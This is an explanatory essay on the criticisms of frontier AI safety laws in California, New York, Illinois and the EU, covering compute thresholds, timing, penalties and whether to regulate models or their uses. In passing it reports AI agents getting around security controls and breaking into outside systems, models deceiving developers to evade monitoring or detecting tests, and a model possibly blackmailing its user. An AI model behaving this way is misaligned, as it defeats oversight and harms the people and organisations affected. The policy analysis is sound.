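# Objections to early safety laws for frontier AI models: timing, vagueness, enforcement and cost

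## What do frontier AI safety laws require, and of whom?

Frontier AI safety laws are statutes that place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted the first such duties in 2024 as part of its much larger AI Act. California followed in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. An earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, passed the state legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The American laws address a narrow class of disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a damaging cyberattack without human supervision. They leave bias, copyright and lost jobs to other rules.

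Critics have attacked these laws since the first drafts, and much of the argument depends on which models the laws cover, which documents a company must produce, who reads them, and what the penalty is for a breach.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. That description is too vague for a law, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it. Legislators therefore defined frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, which a company can measure.

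During training, a developer's computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", by running the model over huge quantities of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that this takes. All four American texts set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of data, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens just exceeds the threshold.

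Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they run. SB 1047 defined both, and its "computing cluster" was a set of linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. A slower cluster would take longer, but the law would still cover the model.

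None of this measures danger directly. Compute stands in for capability, and capability for risk, and critics dispute both steps.

### Rules before release and liability after harm

Most of the law on dangerous products applies after harm has occurred. A person usually has to be injured before they can sue, and a court then decides whether the maker took reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person in the same position would have taken.

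A pre-deployment rule is a duty that a developer must meet before it releases a model. A developer can break such a rule even if its model never harms anyone. For example, if a law requires a risk report by the day of release, a developer that releases a model without one violates the law that day.

None of the measures described here is a licensing scheme, which would require an official to approve each model before the public could use it. New York and Illinois come closest, since a large developer there may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact people, so filing it is more like registering a company than getting a drug approved.

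### SB 1047, the bill that failed

SB 1047 never took effect, but later drafters copied from it or departed from it. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto reached the Senate on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's bill history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company also became the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one heavily enough, that is, trained it further on additional data.

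Accounts of the bill differ on the fine-tuning threshold. The text that passed requires both at least 3×10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million. An analysis of an earlier draft for the California Assembly lists only the number of operations, which is probably why some summaries omit the cost.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut it down completely, and write what the bill called a "safety and security protocol". Later laws call this a framework, meaning a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer was following it, and the developer had to publish a copy, with redactions where secrecy was necessary.

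The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

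The bill would have required developers to undergo a yearly outside audit starting in 2026, to have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance each year, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to identify any customer using enough of it to train a covered model.

The state's Attorney General was responsible for enforcement. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The developer could also have to pay damages. A developer that failed to publish its protocol, but caused no harm or imminent threat, faced no percentage penalty, though the Attorney General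 could still ask a court to order it to comply.

### The European Union's duties

Most of the AI Act covers AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. A separate part covers the general-purpose models that such systems can be built on, and is the European counterpart of the American laws.

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. The lower tier covers a great many models. According to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025), which reprints a European Commission announcement, the Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language. Among other things, the providers of these models (the Act's word for developers) must publish a summary of their training data. The upper tier starts at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Above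 it, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise.

Providers in the upper tier must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Article 55 of the Act also requires them to report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can sign and follow as one way to show that they comply. Most of the relevant providers have signed it.

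Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described this change just before it took effect. In the year between, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, collected information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Office still tries these talks first, but if they fail, it can now demand access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

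Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed on 3 August 2026 that enforcement had begun the day before.

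### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that his signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois followed it, and large parts of the three laws now match word for word.

SB 53 replaces the training-cost test with one based on company revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other training by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large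 developers.

A large developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has become capable of causing a catastrophe, what it does then, how it guards unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company, not the state, sets the danger thresholds and chooses the safeguards, but breaking its own framework violates state law. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

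The pre-deployment rule itself requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Leading companies already publish long documents of this kind, called system cards, alongside new models, and a system card that contains the required information satisfies the law.

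SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

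A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers actual catastrophes, as well as theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if death or injury results. Even if nobody is hurt, it also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

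SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger or a violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models must also provide transparency reports and incident reports.

SB 53 takes effect on 1 January 2026. The law doesn't specify a start date, so it follows California's default rule, under which an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after enactment. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) both give the 2026 date. The law also mentions 1 January 2027 several times, as the date by which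 state agencies start issuing their own reports.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after reaching a deal to change it. An accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, replaced the original article with a near-copy of SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties, which were $10 million and $30 million in the first version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

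The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps California's definitions and differs from SB 53 mainly in reporting and supervision. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, and large developers pay its running costs. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years or face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

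Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement, which neither California nor New York has. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

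The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for incident reports and disclosure statements apply from that date, but those for a framework and an audit apply from 1 January 2028. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

| Measure | Who it covers | What developers owe | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | In force |
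|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million; also fine-tuned versions at 3×10^25 operations or more and over $10 million | Safety protocol before training; risk assessment before release; yearly audit and compliance statement; incident reports in 72 hours | Attorney General | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger; damages extra | Never (vetoed September 2024) |
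| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models over 10^23 operations; stricter duties above 10^25 | Training-data summary; in the upper tier, notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, serious-incident reports | European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency report by release; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
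| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same documents as SB 53; disclosure statement every two years; incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same documents as SB 53; yearly outside audit; yearly disclosure statement; incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

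### The objections and who makes them

Critics say that these laws came too early, cover the wrong models, use terms too vague to follow, cannot be enforced and cost too much. The critics include technology trade associations, venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, and many people who build or study open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Supporters include the legislators who wrote the bills, such as the California senator Scott Wiener, and advocacy groups. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three of these groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported.

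## Was it too early to write such laws?

Critics of SB 1047 called it premature for four independent reasons. Some thought the disasters named in the bill were speculative. Others accepted that a disaster was possible but said nobody yet knew how to test a model for one, so a law would hold companies to bad methods. Some worried that AI changes too fast for any statute, since rules written for one generation of models would not fit the next. Others said existing law already dealt with the harms AI was actually causing.

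### The critics' case in 2024

The trade association NetChoice (2024) made the objection most bluntly, in a joint industry letter asking Governor Newsom for a veto. "These harms are theoretical," it wrote, adding that there were no real-world examples of anyone misusing a large AI model to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a milder version of the argument in a letter to Scott Wiener, the bill's author (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. A week later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill.

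Lofgren also thought the science of AI safety was too young to support a law. The standards, benchmarks and tests that a developer would need in order to comply were "significantly underdeveloped", and the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist.

Anthropic, which wanted regulation, made the most detailed argument of this kind. In July 2024 it told the California Assembly that it could not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic 2024). Its leaders had spent months drafting a policy for managing catastrophic risk, the kind of document the bill would have required, and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Such policies were still "wet clay", the company wrote, and an overly prescriptive law risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices for the long term. Anthropic wanted the state to police only companies' honesty before a disaster, and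 to hold them liable after one.

That letter was about the July draft, which would have created a new state agency to write guidance and let the state sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred. In August the legislature dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) still disliked some remaining provisions, such as the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors. But the strongest form of the lock-in objection applies to the July draft, not the amended bill that Newsom vetoed.

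Critics argued in several ways that existing law was enough. In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that AI-assisted weapons should be stopped by controlling the physical tools needed to make them, and that the country already had robust controls on many physical threats. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado's argument to dispute it.

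In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If the law made motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful, so Ng thought regulators should focus on the blender and the bomb. Anthropic made a point about laptops in its July letter that also applies to motors. A laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse. Ng's answer was that users regularly trick models out of their refusals, and that anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Ng is right that this safeguard is unreliable, but motor makers have no such safeguard at all, which weakens the comparison.

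Fei-Fei Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that the bill's most alarming fault was that it ignored bias and deepfakes. This was a weak complaint about California, because the state was considering those issues separately. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, listed nine other bills then before the legislature on deepfakes, discrimination, election material and the labelling of AI content. Neither Li nor Ng opposed regulation in general. Li offered to help Wiener write a better bill, and Ng told Fortune (2024) that sensible proposals existed but that this wasn't one of them.

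### Newsom's veto

By September 2024 the bill had split the AI industry and the Democratic Party. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI, the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed it. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported it.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wrote that any framework had to keep pace with it. He criticised the bill for singling out large models regardless of how they were used, and he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

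So Newsom was asking for much less than NetChoice was. A trajectory analysis is a forecast from measured trends, and a government can have one before anybody is hurt. But Newsom didn't explain in his veto message which finding the bill lacked. Wiener called the suggestion that it had no empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor had declared the risks urgent while urging caution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed a sharper inconsistency, which was that Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" while vetoing a bill that mainly required companies to adopt them.

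Newsom then proposed a task force, led by Li, to design new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that Li's start-up had raised $230 million, which gave the governor's chief adviser a stake in the outcome. On the other side, Wiener's office had helped Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, place an op-ed supporting the bill.

### Early rules lack evidence, late rules lack leverage

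The problem of when to regulate a new technology is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government can change its course easily, but nobody knows yet what the harms will be. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

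According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Collingridge criticised the dilemma himself and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable, although people often cite the dilemma as a reason to give up. His approach favours rules that a government can revise easily when it learns more. Amodei reached much the same view in the August letter. He argued that fast progress made regulation urgent but also meant that methods for reducing risk were constantly changing, so the law should require a safety process without prescribing its contents. He thought prescriptive rules might make sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years".

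Supporters of SB 1047 thought the critics overlooked the problem with waiting. Wiener replied to Lofgren's point about missing standards that the federal standards institute had already published detailed draft guidance, and that the bill referred to outside standards so that its requirements could change. He wrote that if lawmakers waited until standards were completely clear, the result would be "to never enact any legislation at all".

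Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave a more specific reason to act quickly. People were using an openly released image model to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale, and no one could take the model back. More capable models were on the way, and Bengio argued that "we cannot wait for their open release before acting". Collingridge described leverage that fades over years, but leverage over an open model disappears on the day it is released.

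Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, called for "legislation with real teeth". Hinton, Bengio and two other professors wrote to California's leaders that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and that dropping the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake" (Pillay and Booth, 2024, *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill*). The laboratory employees wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

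Two former OpenAI employees answered the argument that such laws were premature because no disaster had happened. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, listed lapses at OpenAI, including an early release of GPT-4 in India that broke the company's own safety procedures. They wrote that these lapses had caused no catastrophe "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". Casper and colleagues make the same point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. Each success made the engineers more confident, though the fault had not been fixed.

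Casper and colleagues also argue that demands for more evidence are a familiar way to delay regulation. They set a passage from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The comparison proves less than they suggest. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was working to obscure it. In 2024 much of the evidence about AI and weapons didn't exist yet. The more useful parallel is that companies may hold the evidence lawmakers are waiting for and have no reason to release it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong.

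### The California Report and the case for disclosure first

Newsom's expert group turned that observation into a policy. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The final version of its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 and takes no position on any bill.

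Bengio's International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce useless rules, while waiting may leave society unprepared. One response is to start with rules that produce evidence. Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, so requiring them to publish the results would show lawmakers how close those abilities are. Incident reports would show what goes wrong after release, whistleblower protections would help bring out what a company would rather leave out, and outside evaluators would check the rest. These rules would impose some paperwork even if the danger turned out to be small, but if it turned out to be large, lawmakers would have evidence on which to base a stricter law.

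Bommasani and colleagues argue that models, simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases all count as evidence, not only past harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. But they adopt one idea from the critics and recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk.

Much of the argument about timing rests on history. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. Twelve years later a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. The student was convicted under a 1986 computer-crime law, but the weaknesses the worm had exploited remained as the internet grew. Cigarette makers knew from their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements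 stressing doubt about the harm. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative.

The Morris case also bears on whether existing law is enough. Courts provided oversight without a special statute, but they acted afterwards, against one person, and nobody was required to fix the network.

These cases are well told, but they all support regulating early. Bommasani and colleagues follow the stories of costly delay with three short examples of regulation that worked: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. They include no technology that an early law stunted, which is the case a critic would most want to see. Their tobacco example also shows the limits of disclosure, since companies with facts to hide can publish a great deal and still mislead. They recognise this, so they also want outside verification. SB 53 took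 up their proposals on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, but did not require an outside audit.

### What arrived in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on biological risk changed quickly. In February 2025 OpenAI rated the risk from one of its systems as "medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. In April it reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues, who collected these findings, wrote that the evidence had grown even in the three months between their draft and their final text.

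Most of this evidence came from the developers' own tests, and taking a precaution doesn't prove that there was a danger. But it is the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for, and it was available less than nine months after his veto.

In cybersecurity, the evidence went beyond tests to real incidents. In an August 2024 letter, Amodei had predicted serious misuse in cybersecurity or biology, potentially "in as little as 1-3 years". By November 2026, risks once hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns", according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. Their examples are models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and that got into outside databases without permission. Singer and Cuéllar also worked on the California Report, so they are partly judging their own approach, but the incidents are on record. In one, at the AI company Hugging Face,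 hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and broke into another organisation's systems.

The mass-casualty predictions have not come true. No one is known to have killed large numbers of people with a weapon that a frontier model helped them build, so NetChoice's sentence about third parties and mass casualties is still true. Supporters had talked mostly about terrorists and hackers asking a model for help, but the most striking incidents of 2026 involved agents exceeding the limits their own developers had set. Supporters had mentioned that danger too, but rarely as their main example.

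SB 1047's duties would mostly have suited these events. The bill required developers to have a means of shutdown and to report any case in which a model acted without a user's request and so demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Those provisions fit a runaway agent rather well. SB 53, by contrast, has no general shutdown requirement.

The numbers in the bill have held up less well. Soon after the veto, developers began to get large gains by having models do more computing while answering a question, which training compute does not measure. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability also fell. A threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million therefore covers fewer of the models that matter than its drafters expected. The bill also did not restrict the use of AI to build better AI, which is what most worries California's legislators now. The critics who said a 2024 law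 wouldn't fit 2026 models were partly right, but that is as much a reason to update the threshold as to have no law.

The lock-in claim is harder to judge, because nobody has tested it. A law that prescribed the tests of 2024 would have become outdated. Researchers have since found that models can often tell when they are being tested, so a good result may mean little. But SB 1047 let developers choose their tests and required them to take reasonable care.

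Existing rules on laboratory equipment and dangerous materials still make it harder for a would-be attacker to get a biological weapon, but they don't address intrusions by software. Computer-crime statutes generally depend on what a person intended, so they don't fit well when an AI agent breaks into a database without being told to.

### Who changed position

Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying it preferred disclosure to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." Amodei had described SB 1047 less harshly in 2024, when he called the protocols it required "flexible policies" whose details were up to the companies. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, later supported the Illinois law and its yearly audits. Li, who had also opposed SB 1047, co-led the report that SB 53 drew on.

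This change was smaller than it may look. SB 53 was a lighter law than the one these critics had fought, and Anthropic noted that it would formalise what many leading companies were already doing. A company gives up little by endorsing a rule it already follows, and may gain if its rivals have to follow it too. Li and Ng had also said in 2024 that they would accept a better bill. Support for the claim that no law was yet justified did weaken, however. The US government also took a partial step towards regulation in June 2026, when it introduced a voluntary framework for testing models before release. This implied that such tests are useful but left open whether a law should require them.

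By December 2026, some people building the models wanted laws that went well beyond SB 53. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that in 2027 governments would have to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law", because industry standards alone were not enough. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported his remark along with two bills that California legislators had just introduced.

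Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would toughen SB 53. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to the post *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let the state decide how fast developers build AI, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take precautions but left them free to build what they liked. SB 27 targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Developers would have to publish independently verified monthly figures showing how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could cap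 the computing used for frontier research, delay a company's own use of new models to automate that research, and require a minimum share of computing for risk reduction.

California's Attorney General sponsors both bills, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed them. One well-known OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about capping research at a fraction of a company's computing power. Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, also endorsed SB 27, but wrote that he would not have backed such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk.

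The objection that it is too early to legislate applies more strongly to this bill. Full recursive self-improvement has not happened, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, says only that it could "possibly" begin in 2027 and that there is great uncertainty. No one has experience with capping research computing either, so the state would be guessing at first. The bill therefore lets officials change the limits as they learn, but this gives them the kind of wide latitude that Anthropic objected to in July 2024.

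### The case that caution was right

The best argument for the veto today is that the delay was short and California benefited from it. SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025 if Newsom had signed it, and SB 53 took effect exactly a year later. No AI catastrophe happened in between, and most leading developers were publishing safety policies anyway. SB 53 was endorsed by a major developer, inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and covers some things SB 1047 did not spell out, such as a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Amodei had warned in 2024 that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate safety regulation with burdensome or illogical rules. A rushed law that failed might have made both SB 53 and AB 1 impossible.

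This argument has merit, but a year without a disaster is weak evidence for it. If the chance of a disaster in 2025 was a few per cent, the most likely result was no disaster, and the veto would then look wise whether or not the risk had been worth taking. The argument also supports only the kind of caution Newsom showed. He vetoed a bill, commissioned a study and signed a lighter law within twelve months, before any of the harms in question had occurred. If he had waited for the real-world mass-casualty case that NetChoice said was missing, California would still have no frontier AI law.

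The same argument is also harder to make against SB 27. A year's delay was tolerable in 2024 because legislators could expect to return to much the same problem. If Woodside's date is right, AI systems could be running the research themselves before a second attempt at the bill took effect.

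## Do the laws cover the right models?

A law written for dangerous models may cover large models that people put to harmless uses, or miss small models that are dangerous. Newsom made both complaints in his message vetoing SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill would therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

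Extending the law to small models would address the first complaint but worsen the second, and exempting low-risk uses would do the reverse. Only a test based on danger itself would resolve both, and Newsom did not propose one. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also takes no account of how customers use a model. The legislature did concede his first point, finding, in AGORA's copy of the law, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

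### Models or uses?

Newsom's second complaint is part of a wider dispute over whether laws should govern AI models or their uses. The best argument for governing uses is that a general-purpose tool has no level of risk until somebody uses it. The same model can plan a holiday or look for holes in a bank's software. Andrew Ng's comparison with an electric motor made a version of this argument. Rules on uses also leave developers free to experiment, and they make the people who know the setting responsible for managing the risk. For example, a hospital knows what a wrong dose does to a patient, which the company that trained the model may not know.

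But rules on uses can cost more than rules on models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have made businesses write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or a similar opportunity. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The employer in the paper's example is a small business, which the bill exempted, but a larger one would have had the same problem. HB 1709 would have applied to any sizeable company that used AI in hiring or lending, few of which could have explained how the model worked, while SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers.

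That is an argument about cost, and it doesn't show that uses are the wrong thing to regulate. The better reply is that some dangers exist before a model has any customers. A model may learn during training to deceive its testers, which the eventual user can neither detect nor fix. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a duty on the user is useless if the danger is that the model will blackmail that user. Thieves may copy a model's weights before release. A developer may also use an unreleased model for its own research or to trade in financial markets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a whole company, because a model can do harm without ever reaching the public.

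*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) deals with some of this through two requirements that a rule on customers' uses could not impose. A large developer's framework must cover unreleased weights and internal use. The developer must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Criminals are also a problem for the use-based view. Someone who uses a model to build a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and another rule about uses will not stop them. Newsom's criteria of high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data describe a hospital's or bank's use of a model well, but not a terrorist's.

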